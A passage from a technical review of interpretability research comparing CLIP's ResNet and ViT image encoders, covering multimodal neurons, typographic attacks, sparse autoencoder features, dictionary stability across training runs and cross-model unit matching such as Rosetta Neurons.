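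In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) studied the same weakness with colour names, also in a ResNet version of CLIP. They printed names such as "red" on a white background in a colour other than the one named, then asked CLIP for the colour of the letters. CLIP answered correctly for 16.7 percent of the images and gave the colour named by the word for 81.1 percent.

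They then looked for the neurons responsible for this, using 495,000 images of colour names written on coloured backgrounds. In each image, the colour named by the word, the colour of the letters and the colour of the background were all different. For each neuron, they took the images that activated it most and calculated the share of the total activation that came from images with a given colour as the word, the letters or the background. For example, if three images have activations of 5, 3 and 2, and only the first two contain the written word "red", the share for that word is (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8.

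Some neurons responded only to a colour, some to any writing, and some to one colour name. A smaller group responded to the same colour whether it appeared as a written name, as the colour of the letters or as the background. No image contained the same colour in two roles, so these neurons must have responded to each role separately. Arias and colleagues found them in earlier layers than Goh and colleagues had studied, which makes sense for a property as simple as colour. The test covers words and colours but not drawings of objects, so it partly replicates the 2021 finding in a ResNet.

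### Abstract themes in ViT neurons

The first work on CLIP's ViT encoders examined whether their neurons represent similarly abstract subjects. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) optimized images to maximize the sum of an MLP hidden unit's activations over all patches. Optimizing images for the queries, keys and values of the attention layers had given mostly noisy patterns. For each MLP neuron, they also collected the ImageNet images that activated it most.

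Ghiasi and colleagues interpret the theme of one neuron in layer 10 of a CLIP ViT as morbidity. Its optimized image resembles skulls and tombstones, and its top ImageNet images include bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons. Another neuron in that layer seems to respond to music. Its optimized image shows a disco ball, and its top images include boomboxes, loudspeakers, a record player and a performer. A neuron in layer 5 responds to images made up of separate pictures side by side, such as a before-and-after pair, and other neurons respond to views from above or to many copies of an object.

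The researchers contrasted these neurons with those of ViTs trained only as image classifiers, which seemed to respond to single objects or common backgrounds. They visualized features in 38 vision-only models, but they based the contrast with CLIP on examples and did not compare the number of abstract neurons in the two kinds of model. ImageNet's categories also differ greatly from the captions CLIP learned from, so the training data could explain the contrast as well as the objective.

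Ghiasi and colleagues did not run the full test. They showed seven photographs each for the morbidity and music neurons, with each set related in meaning, but did not test either neuron with a drawing of a skull or the printed word "death". A neuron could respond to skeletons, zombies and weapons because they often appear together in horror films and Halloween pictures, without responding to related words. The study shows that single ViT neurons can respond to a broad theme, which is only part of what neuron 244 does.

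### From a neuron to CLIP's output

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied how neurons affect the model's output. Their earlier work on attention heads had shown that CLIP's MLP layers affect the output mainly through later heads, so they calculated each neuron's "second-order effect", which follows its output through one later attention head at a time and then directly to the model's output.

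Leaving out normalization, the second-order effect of a neuron on image I is

φ(I) = Σ_h c_h(I) · v_h, where c_h(I) = Σ_i a_i,h(I) · p_i(I)

The first sum runs over all heads h in later layers, and the second over all tokens i. The neuron's activation at token i is p_i, and a_i,h is the attention from the class token to that token in head h. The vector v_h is the direction in which head h passes on the neuron's output, in the space that CLIP's images and captions share. It depends only on the model's weights, so it is the same for every image.

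Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 at one token and zero elsewhere. One head gives that token an attention weight of 0.5 and has the direction (1, 0). Another gives it a weight of 0.25 and has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The neuron's combined effect is 4 × 0.5 × (1, 0) + 4 × 0.25 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). In another image the second head might contribute more, which would turn the effect towards (0.6, 0.8).

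The researchers applied this method to CLIP ViT-B/32, a 12-layer model with 32-pixel patches. They computed average effects from about 5,000 ImageNet training images and measured accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. The effects were strongest in layers 8 to 10, and each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2 percent of images. Replacing each neuron's effect with its component along a single direction, plus a constant, barely changed accuracy.

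Replacing all the second-order effects of layer 9 with their averages reduced accuracy to 29.6 percent. When the researchers instead replaced the activations of the layer's neurons and let the later layers respond, accuracy was 52.3 percent. Later layers can partly make up for the missing information, so measuring how the final output changes when a neuron is removed understates what that neuron normally contributes.

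Each neuron's direction lies in the same space as CLIP's captions, so the researchers could describe that direction as a weighted sum of a few words or phrases. Neuron 4 in layer 9 corresponds to "snowy", "frost" and "advent", among others. Neuron 2914 corresponds to "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", and its strongest images include both cars and boats. Gandelsman and colleagues describe the neurons as polysemantic, although it is hard to say whether a neuron that responds to cars and yachts is polysemantic or represents one broad theme.

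These words describe each neuron's effect on the model's output, so they aren't evidence of multimodality. The word "snowy" means that neuron 4 pushes the output towards captions about snow, not that it responds to a picture of the printed word. The researchers did not test whether it does, nor did they compare a single neuron's responses to photographs and drawings of the same subject. They repeated their accuracy measurements on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings, cartoons and sketches. The effects were again concentrated in a few images, but each measurement covered a whole layer rather than a single neuron.

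They did show that the descriptions predict mistakes. For pairs of categories such as dogs and deer, they used the most relevant neurons to find words linked to the wrong category, then had an image generator combine the objects those words name with the right category. CLIP classified an average of 22.7 out of 100 generated dog images as deer, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. The rates for four other pairs were between 5.3 and 8 percent. Like the typographic attack, this method uses an association inside a neuron, but it misleads CLIP with an object instead of a word.

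### SAE features and written words

More recent studies of CLIP's ViT encoders mostly use SAEs. Hugo Fry's *Towards multimodal interpretability* (2024) is an early example, using ImageNet images. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream of every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32.

To measure how specifically each feature affects the output, they set the feature to a high value in every patch and compared the probabilities that CLIP gave to thousands of words before and after. The score is the sum of the squared changes. If the feature moves all the probability to n words equally, the score is n × (1/n)² = 1/n, so a threshold of 0.10 corresponds to ten words. In layer 11, 1,322 of 12,000 features passed this threshold, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to one word. A "dragon" feature, for instance,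 strongly raised the probability of "dragon".

A quarter of the SAE features in that layer gave access to about 550 of 5,000 words, while a quarter of the neurons gave access to about 50. Features and neurons are steerable in similar proportions, so much of the SAE's advantage comes from having many more features than the layer has neurons.

Joseph and colleagues did not test whether the dragon feature, a natural candidate for a multimodal feature, responds to a photograph, a drawing and the printed word. They measured its effect on the output, not what activates it. They also found features that were most strongly activated by images containing writing. Suppressing such features made CLIP less likely to follow a misleading word, and worked best in the middle layers.

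Typographic attacks also work on CLIP's ViT encoders. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced them to a set of attention heads in the second half of the layers. These heads pick up information about written words and pass it to the class token. Switching them off raised accuracy by up to 22.06 percent on ImageNet-100 images with misleading words, while accuracy on the ordinary images fell by less than 1 percent.

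However, a successful typographic attack doesn't show that a ViT has multimodal neurons. Suppose an image of a dog has the word "tiger" printed on it. The captions for dog and tiger have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Some heads respond only to the animal and contribute (3, 0), while others respond only to writing and contribute (0, 4). The sum is (3, 4), whose cosine similarity is 0.6 with the dog caption and 0.8 with the tiger caption, so CLIP chooses tiger. Without the heads for writing, the output is (3, 0) and CLIP chooses dog. The attack works even though no unit in this example responds to both the animal and the word.

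The results in *Dyslexify* fit this picture fairly well. If the same heads carried information about both words and objects, switching them off should have damaged the classification of ordinary images much more than it did. The two kinds of information seem to stay separate through at least part of the model. They could still combine in a neuron of one of the last MLP layers, or they might combine only in the final sum.

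The studies differ in what they examined, but none of them reports a unit that passed the test with a photograph, a drawing and a word:

| Study | Part of CLIP's ViT | Unit | Evidence about the unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ghiasi and colleagues | Layers 5 and 10 | Neuron | Optimized images and related ImageNet images |
| Gandelsman and colleagues | Mainly layers 8 to 10 | Neuron | Effect on the output and related ImageNet images |
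| Joseph and colleagues | Residual stream, all layers | Direction | Effect on the output and top images, including images of writing |
| Hufe and colleagues | Second half of the layers | Attention head | Effect of switching it off on images with added words |

*Interpretable and Testable Vision* (2025) used SAEs to compare widely used models and found meaningful differences between the concepts that different training objectives produce, which supports the view that captions matter. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) scored SAE features in several CLIP encoders by how much they depend on the surrounding context. The score could help separate a feature for single letters from one that needs a whole word, but it doesn't measure whether a feature responds to both a word and a picture of the same thing.

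"Multimodal" can also refer to pictures and actual text, as opposed to pictures of text. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on the shared output space of CLIP and three similar models. Most concepts were active only for images or only for captions, and links between pairs of concepts connected the two modalities. A feature that responds only to images could still be multimodal in Goh and colleagues' sense, because their photographs, drawings and printed words are all images.

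### Multimodal neurons in language models

Some research also uses the name "multimodal neurons" for neurons inside a language model that receives image tokens. Schwettmann and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a transformer that had learned from text alone and then received images converted into its input format. They found neurons that respond to particular image content and promote related words, and changing these neurons' activations could remove a concept from the model's caption. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reported exploratory evidence of SAE features shared by images and text in multimodal language models. These results concern how a language model connects images with words. Neither study tested whether an image encoder represents a drawn spider and the printed word "spider"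 with the same unit, so they do not count as a retest of the CLIP finding.

### The ResNet and ViT encoders

The methods developed for CLIP's ViT encoders don't transfer directly to its ResNets. A ViT's output is a sum of contributions from all layers. A ResNet also adds each block's output to its input, but then sets negative values to zero, so its final output is no longer a simple sum of the layers' contributions. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) presents a way around this for the last layer.

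CLIP's ResNet encoders end with attention pooling, an attention layer that combines all image positions into one vector. The layer averages the image tokens to create a class token and keeps only that token's output. Bu and Gandelsman could therefore split this output into one contribution for each pair of a neuron in the last convolutional layer and a head in the pooling layer. As in the ViT, each contribution is a fixed direction scaled by an amount that depends on the image.

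They tested this on RN50x16, a larger relative of the model that Goh and colleagues studied:

| What replaces the original contributions | Accuracy on ImageNet |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (original model) | 70.7% |
| One direction per neuron-head pair | 70.7% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% |
| Four directions per neuron | 70.0% |

A neuron in the ResNet can affect the output in several ways, depending on which heads pass on its activation. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies in general, while the pair it forms with head 21 responds most to clothing with butterflies on it. Many pairs are still polysemantic. Keeping the 20 percent of pairs with the strongest contributions and replacing the rest with their averages reduced accuracy by only about 5 percent.

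In ViT-B/32, one direction per neuron was enough to keep accuracy almost unchanged. This was a less demanding test than the ResNet experiment, so it doesn't show that ViT neurons are simpler. In the ResNet, the neuron contributions make up the entire output, so any error affects all of it. In the ViT, the researchers replaced the second-order effects of one layer at a time and left everything else intact. The first direction also explained only 48.2 percent of the variance in the second-order effects of layer 9, so each neuron may have more than one role.

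Neither study ran the three-way test. Bu and Gandelsman looked at the ImageNet images that each neuron or pair affected most, as the ViT studies did. Like the text labels for the ViT, theirs describe a neuron's effect on the output, so the label "butterfly" does not mean that the neuron responds to the printed word.

The two encoders also differ in where the neurons are. In RN50x4, all the information the model uses to describe an image passes through about 2,560 neurons in the last convolutional layer, so a neuron there that responds to both spiders and the word "spider" is directly in the path to the output. In a ViT, information can bypass any MLP layer by staying in the residual stream, and attention heads make most of the direct contributions to the output. A ViT could therefore combine words and pictures without any single MLP neuron that responds to both.

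Attention pooling might also explain differences, since it makes CLIP's ResNets partly transformers. But the neurons that Goh and colleagues studied come before the pooling layer, so convolutions alone compute their activations. The pooling layer could have affected them only through training, for example by favouring neurons useful to its heads. Multimodal neurons evidently don't need an attention layer before them, but it remains unknown whether a network that does much of its computation with attention also develops them.

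Model size is also a confound. The well-known ResNet results come from RN50x4 and RN50x16, while the transformer results come mainly from ViT-B/32. Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in ResNets of several sizes, so a modest difference in size probably wouldn't eliminate them. But it could affect how well a model recognizes text, and so could patch size. ViT-B/32 divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into only 49 patches, and a short printed word may fit inside one patch or fall across several.

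Finding a multimodal neuron in RN50x4 but none in ViT-B/32 therefore wouldn't be enough to attribute the difference to attention. Methods that match units by their activations on the same images, such as Rosetta Neurons, could suggest pairs of units to compare across the two encoders. The images would have to include printed words, because two spider detectors can respond the same way to every photograph but differently to text.

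### The same test for both encoders

Goh and colleagues' test would be easy to repeat on a ViT. Researchers could choose a few hundred subjects and prepare a photograph and a drawing of each, both without writing, along with its printed name. The controls would include photographs, drawings and names of other subjects, as well as invented words in the same typeface, since a neuron that responds to any writing would otherwise seem to recognize a name.

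The score should depend on the weakest of the three responses. Suppose one unit has activations of 6, 4 and 5 for the photograph, the drawing and the word, and another has 9, 7 and 0. The averages are 5 and 5.3, so averaging would rank the second unit higher even though it doesn't respond to the word. Using the smallest value gives scores of 4 and 0. Subtracting the strongest response to a control would then lower the scores of units that respond to everything.

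In the ResNet, researchers would apply the test to the neurons in the last convolutional layer and to the features of an SAE trained on that layer. In the ViT, they would test the MLP neurons and SAE features of every layer, and record activations at the patch tokens as well as the class token, because nobody knows where the model combines the two kinds of information. Printing each word at several sizes and positions would show how much the results depend on the patch grid. The comparison would be fairest between two encoders that read printed words with similar accuracy.

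Finding a direction in the final output that responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of spiders and the printed word "spider" should not count as a success. Such a direction is almost guaranteed, because CLIP learns to match both photographs and drawings of spiders with captions about spiders, and the typographic attacks show that printed words can have a similar effect. A unit in layer 8 that responded to all three would be more informative, because it would show that the ViT combines them before it has to match a caption.

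Switching off the heads identified in *Dyslexify* would further test any unit that passes. If the unit stops responding to the printed name but still responds to the photograph and the drawing, it combines information that reached it by separate routes. If all three responses weaken, the heads probably carry more than information about writing. If none of them changes, the unit must get its information about words from elsewhere, perhaps from patches that already contain enough of the word to identify it.

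## Individual neurons or learned directions: how the choice affects what is found

The Circuits researchers mostly studied single neurons, while recent work on ViTs mostly studies directions that an SAE has learned. The two sets of results therefore differ in both architecture and unit of analysis, and either could explain a difference in what they found.

Suppose InceptionV1 and a ViT both represent curves at twelve orientations, but eight of these directions align with single neurons in InceptionV1 and none do in the ViT. A search through individual neurons would find eight curve detectors in InceptionV1 and none in the ViT. Comparing InceptionV1's neurons with the ViT's SAE features would instead show eight in InceptionV1 and twelve in the ViT, making the ViT's family seem more complete. Of these comparisons, only one that used a good SAE on each network would find all twelve in both.

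Features may line up with individual neurons more often in InceptionV1 than in a ViT, because InceptionV1 sets negative values to zero separately for each neuron. This can cleanly remove weak evidence for a feature if the feature has its own neuron. The residual stream of a ViT has no such step. Layers read from it and add to it through learned matrices, so a different set of axes would work almost as well as the existing 768 coordinates. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) makes this point about language models, calling the axes of their residual stream arbitrary. Each hidden unit in a ViT's MLP layers does pass through a nonlinear function, so these units are a closer counterpart to InceptionV1's neurons.

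### SAE features in InceptionV1

Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* keeps the network fixed and changes only the unit of analysis, from individual neurons to SAE features. Gorton trained SAEs on the five earliest layers, from conv2d0 to mixed3b. In mixed3b, the SAE covered only the 5 by 5 branch, where the known curve neurons are. It had 768 features, eight for each of the branch's 96 neurons. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet image for training, favoring positions with large activations because most positions show background and produce small ones.

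Gorton then tested the features with drawn curves, as the Circuits researchers had tested the neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curves at orientations that no neuron covered. A layer can therefore represent a feature that no single neuron represents, and someone who examined only neurons could wrongly conclude that the feature is absent.

The SAE also separated some neurons into simpler parts. Neuron 3b:376 responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, and the SAE split it into a general boundary feature and a fur boundary feature. Neuron 3b:359 responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE mainly split it into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both.

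Gorton suspected that this double-curve feature was a failure of the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on feature activations. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature's maximum activation fell while those of the two single-curve features rose. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but also shows that the features an SAE finds depend on a setting that researchers choose.

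The study gives examples but does not measure how often SAEs improve on neurons. It may also understate what the neurons miss, because an SAE trained on one branch cannot find features spread across several.

### Neurons and SAE features in ViTs

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compares neurons with SAE features within a ViT. For each layer, the researchers randomly sampled 640 visualizations from a mix of the two. They rated each one as interpretable (1), maybe interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0) without knowing which kind it was, and briefly explained what it showed. Because their knowledge of the field might have biased them, they repeated the exercise with 16 non-experts. Both groups rated SAE features as more interpretable than neurons in every layer.

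Ratings were generally lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. Some middle-layer features responded to things that take a lot of effort to recognize, such as vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects.

SAE features also made better circuits than neurons did. The study's class circuits, built from SAE features, preserved most of the correct class's score. Circuits built from neurons with the same method preserved 61.4 percent of the score in the supervised ViT and only 32.4 percent in CLIP, where randomly chosen neurons preserved 25 percent.

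However, the "neurons" in this study seem to be residual stream coordinates, because the SAEs took those as input. If the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, there was little reason to expect its coordinates to be interpretable. Hidden units in the MLP layers might have been easier to interpret. The study also did not rate InceptionV1's neurons, so it cannot show whether ViT neurons are harder to interpret than InceptionV1's.

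*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested how well people could make sense of single units in a range of convolutional networks and ViTs. The researchers had thought larger models might be easier to interpret because, with more units, fewer features would need to share one. They found no practically relevant differences between any of the models. This result fits poorly with the common view that ViT neurons are more polysemantic than those of convolutional networks. Both could be true if people can see what the images that activate a unit most strongly have in common, while unrelated things activate it more weakly.

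### Dictionaries that change between training runs

If an SAE learns a different dictionary, or set of directions, each time researchers train it, some of its features may reflect the training run more than the network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B. The SAEs shared only 30 percent of their features, although the runs differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features a network uses.

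The problem also affects vision models. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of SAE four times each on ImageNet activations from DINOv2 and other models. They compared two dictionaries by pairing their directions to maximize the average cosine similarity. Suppose one run learns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another learns (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The best pairing has similarities of 1 and 0.8, so the score is their average, 0.9.

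For DINOv2, TopK SAEs scored 0.54, and SAEs with an activation penalty scored 0.71. The ViT curve features come from TopK SAEs, so a second training run might have produced a noticeably different set.

Fel and colleagues proposed a remedy, the archetypal SAE, in which every direction must be a weighted average of real activations. In practice they used the centres of 32,000 clusters of activations. A relaxed version that allows small deviations scored 0.93 and explained 89.3 percent of the variance, almost as much as the TopK SAE. The SAE in *Into the Rabbit Hull* follows the same rule.

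Brzozowski and Chung dispute the explanation for this stability. All runs of the archetypal SAE start from the same cluster centres, so their dictionaries are identical before training begins. Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary SAE the same starting point and compared pairs of runs on DINOv2. The distance is 1 minus the average similarity after pairing:

| Type of SAE | Starting dictionary | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
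| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Random | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal | Same cluster centres | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Ordinary | Same cluster centres | 0.068 | 57.0% |

When both had the same start, the ordinary SAE was more consistent than the archetypal SAE. When archetypal SAEs started from different dictionaries in a language model, the distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training. For ordinary SAEs, it fell to 0.17. Agreement between runs is good evidence for a feature only if the runs started out different.

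These tests were small. The DINOv2 test used only images of rabbits, and the language test used one layer of one model. The results make it doubtful that archetypal SAEs find the same features when trained from independent starts, but they don't show that the features are wrong.

Cosine similarity can also exaggerate agreement. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 99/101, or 0.98, because they share a large first number. If we subtract their average, (10, 0), they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. In DINOv2, the average similarity between cluster centres fell from 0.30 to about zero when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. *Archetypal SAE* describes a step that would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung could not find it in the public code.

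In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each SAE feature would have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones had little effect individually. However, the unstable features reflected low-dimensional spaces that recurred across runs, which each SAE had divided differently.

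For example, one SAE might learn the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another learns (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both pairs span the same plane, but no direction in one pair has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any direction in the other. Curve features could easily behave like this, with each SAE learning curves at a different set of orientations. It would therefore be safer to check whether the curve features in each run cover all orientations than to check whether a particular feature reappears.

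### Random networks and random directions

An SAE can also find interpretable features in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A separate language model described what activated each feature, then used the description to judge whether the feature was active in other text. The researchers used the accuracy of these judgements to measure how interpretable the features were.

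In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared. But in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, whereas features in the random models kept responding to one or a few. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may simply preserve structure already in the text.

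Photographs themselves also contain a lot of structure, and a random patch embedding passes on some information about the edges in each patch. An SAE trained on an untrained ViT might well find features that respond most to lines or curves at certain angles. This matters for the curve features in the supervised ViT, which are simple and appear by its second layer. It matters less for multimodal features, because nothing in an untrained network would connect a spider with the printed word "spider".

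Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore miss a rare feature in a ViT even if it reconstructs the activations quite well.

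They also trained SAEs on real language models while forcing every direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. In one comparison, these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of whether changing features could edit one fact without disturbing others, the constrained SAEs scored 0.73, against 0.72 for normal ones.

These SAEs were less random than they sound. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting value can still have a learned component of 0.6 at right angles to it, three quarters as large as the random component. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to around 0.6. Training the directions does seem to help, but a good interpretability score doesn't show that the network uses them.

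A difference in how often the units are active weakens the blind rating of ViT features as evidence. An SAE feature is active on only a few patches, while a coordinate of the residual stream nearly always has some value. The images that activate a rarely active unit may look more alike whatever its direction is. Including in the rating features from an SAE with fixed random directions would show how much of the advantage comes from training.

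### Testing the cause and effect of a feature

Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active, but attention moves information between patches, so the cause may be elsewhere in the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a "despair" feature in CLIP ViT-L/14 that was most active on a patch of background floor but responded to the combination of spilled pills and a frowning face.

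They found the cause by working backwards through the network to estimate how much each patch contributed to the activation. To check these estimates, they started with a blank image and added the original patches in order of their estimated contribution. This restored the feature's activation more effectively than adding the patches where the feature was most active.

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Before layer 9, the only mismatches between where a feature was active and what activated it involved the class token. By layer 22, about 14 percent of the features had a mismatch. It is therefore fairly safe to interpret early curve features from their patches, but riskier to do so for the abstract features that researchers might compare with CLIP's multimodal neurons.

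A small set of test images can be just as misleading. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, found a CLIP feature that responds to images of Brazil, including its flag and the streets of Rio de Janeiro, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. They then looked for a counterpart in DINOv2 and found a feature that responded to the same Brazilian images, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps.

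They had more success with a CLIP feature for accidents, which responds to photographs of car and plane crashes and also to cartoons of crashes. It meets two of the three conditions for a multimodal neuron, but they don't report testing it with the printed word "crash".

Stevens and colleagues also tested what depends on a feature. They used an SAE to encode a ViT's activations, changed one feature, decoded the result and added back the SAE's original reconstruction error. In the earlier toy example, the SAE reconstructed (2, 4) as (2.64, 3.52), an error of (−0.64, 0.48). Halving the active feature gives (1.32, 1.76), and adding the error gives (0.68, 2.24). Without this correction, the activation would have changed from (2, 4) to (2.64, 3.52) even with the feature unchanged.

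Changing features for bird markings altered the predicted species, and suppressing a feature such as "sand" removed sand from a map of the scene while leaving other objects in place. In these experiments, a separate decoder made the prediction directly from the altered activations. To test a curve feature in layer 2, researchers would have to suppress it, run the rest of the ViT, and check whether later shape features become less active. They should also alter random directions by the same amount, because nearly random features did well in Korznikov and colleagues' editing test.

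### A fair comparison between architectures

Even with SAEs on both networks, the result can depend on the type and size of the SAE. *Archetypal SAE* includes a test of whether dictionaries contain the directions that a classifier uses for its categories. For each category, the researchers took the most similar direction in the dictionary, then averaged the similarities. The table compares a ViT with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network:

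| Type of SAE | Number of features | ConvNeXt | ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 512 | 0.168 | 0.132 |
| TopK | About 32,000 | 0.168 | 0.294 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 512 | 0.117 | 0.150 |
| Relaxed archetypal | About 32,000 | 0.558 | 0.501 |

With small dictionaries, ConvNeXt scores higher than the ViT with the TopK SAE but lower with the archetypal SAE. With large dictionaries, both results reverse. Someone who tested only one SAE at one dictionary size could have concluded that either architecture scores higher, depending on the combination they chose.

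To compare curve detectors, researchers should train the same types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on InceptionV1 and the ViT, with several dictionary sizes and several random initializations. They should compare SAEs that explain a similar share of the variance in activations. They should also separately compare InceptionV1's neurons with the hidden units of the ViT's MLP layers. If the SAE features match but the neurons don't, the two networks probably represent the same curves but differ in how these align with neurons.

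The features found also depend on which tokens are studied. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs only on DINOv2's class token and found that it holds almost no information in the early layers. A search for curve features in that token would probably fail, although the patch tokens of a DINOv2 model contain them.

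Both networks should then receive the same images of curves, straight lines and corners. The curves should have radii from 10 to 60 pixels, because existing tests used such different sizes for the two networks, and should appear at different positions relative to the patch grid.

Finally, researchers should decide in advance what counts as a curve detector and apply that rule to every unit. For example, a unit might count if it responds at least twice as strongly to its preferred curve as to any straight line or corner. Checking only a sample can miss a small family. If a layer has 2,000 features and 20 detect curves, a random sample of 200 contains two curve detectors on average, but has about a 12 percent chance of containing none.

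Researchers should apply the same rule to untrained copies of both networks. If it yields 20 curve features in a trained ViT and 18 in an untrained one, most of them probably have little to do with training. If the untrained ViT has only two, training produced most of the features, and a comparison with InceptionV1 becomes much more informative.

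## Matching units across models without choosing features in advance

Most of the tests so far began with a feature already found in a convolutional network. Such a test can show whether a ViT has curve detectors, but not whether curve detectors are typical of the features the two kinds of network share. A ViT could share hundreds of features with a ResNet without having any of the famous ones, or it could share the famous ones and little else.

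The alternative is to run the same images through two models, compare every unit in one with every unit in the other, and only then look at what the matching units respond to.

### Correlation and mutual nearest neighbours

For each image, a unit produces a map of activations with one number per position. If the maps of two units differ in size, researchers stretch the smaller one to fit the larger. The correlation between unit j in model A and unit k in model B is then

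r(j, k) = (1/N) Σ [(a_j − μ_j)/σ_j] × [(b_k − μ_k)/σ_k]

The sum runs over all N positions in all images. Here a_j and b_k are the two units' activations at the same position, and μ and σ are each unit's mean and standard deviation. Suppose one unit has activations of 4, 2, 0 and 2 at four positions, and another has 3, 3, 1 and 1. Both means are 2, and the standard deviations are 1.41 and 1. The products of the deviations are 2, 0, 2 and 0, which average 1, so the correlation is 1/(1.41 × 1) = 0.71.

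Repeating this for every pair of units gives a table. With three units in each model, it might look like this:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The method keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best match. A1 and B1 meet this condition. A2's highest correlation is also with B1, and B2's highest is with A2, so A2 and B2 are unmatched despite a correlation of 0.6. A3 and B3 form a pair with a correlation of only 0.4. The rule depends only on rank, so matched units may be only weakly correlated. A looser version keeps a pair if each unit is among the other's K best matches. With K = 2, the table gives five pairs instead of two.

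The strict rule can undercount families such as the curve detectors. Suppose model A has nine curve detectors, spaced 40 degrees apart, and model B has nine that fall exactly halfway between them. Each detector has two almost equally good matches in the other model, and small random differences determine which is best. On average, only six of the nine would be matched, even though the two families cover the full range of orientations equally well.

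### Rosetta Neurons

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) applied the looser version, with K = 5, to eight models. Five analyse images: three ResNet-50s (one supervised, one from CLIP and one trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2) and two ViTs (one trained with DINO and one with MAE). The other three, BigGAN, StyleGAN-2 and StyleGAN-XL, are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random numbers into images. The comparison includes both convolution and attention, and the two DINO models share a training method despite their different architectures.

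The researchers used a generator as the common reference. They passed 1,600 images it had produced through the other models, then matched the generator's units with those of each model. They counted a generator unit as shared if it matched a unit in every other model. Several units in a generator can do nearly the same thing, so the researchers also matched the generator's units with each other and merged the duplicates.

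This typically left about 50 shared concepts per dataset. A dataset might be cat photographs or a single ImageNet class, such as the Briard, a dog breed. For the tench, a fish that people in ImageNet photographs often hold up to the camera, the concepts included the person's head, hand and shirt, the fish, contours, shading and skin tone. In other datasets, they included noses, ears and the colour red.

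The researchers did not include InceptionV1 among the models, and none of the concepts they name is a curve detector or a high-low frequency detector. A contour unit might depend on curve detectors, but they identified the concepts by looking at a few example images and did not vary the orientation or curvature of a line. The absence of curve detectors from the named concepts is not good evidence that ViTs and ResNets don't share them. The method misses a feature present in all five image-analysing models if the generator has no single unit for it, or if a ViT represents it as a direction across many neurons.

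The study also includes a misleading match. The matched units seem to represent a dog's tongue, but in a picture of a dog with its mouth closed, units in StyleGAN-XL and the DINO ResNet were both active where the tongue would normally be. The researchers acknowledge that their method can pick up such spurious correlations. Using images from a single class probably makes this worse, because tongues, noses and the lower part of a dog's face nearly always appear together in pictures of Briards.

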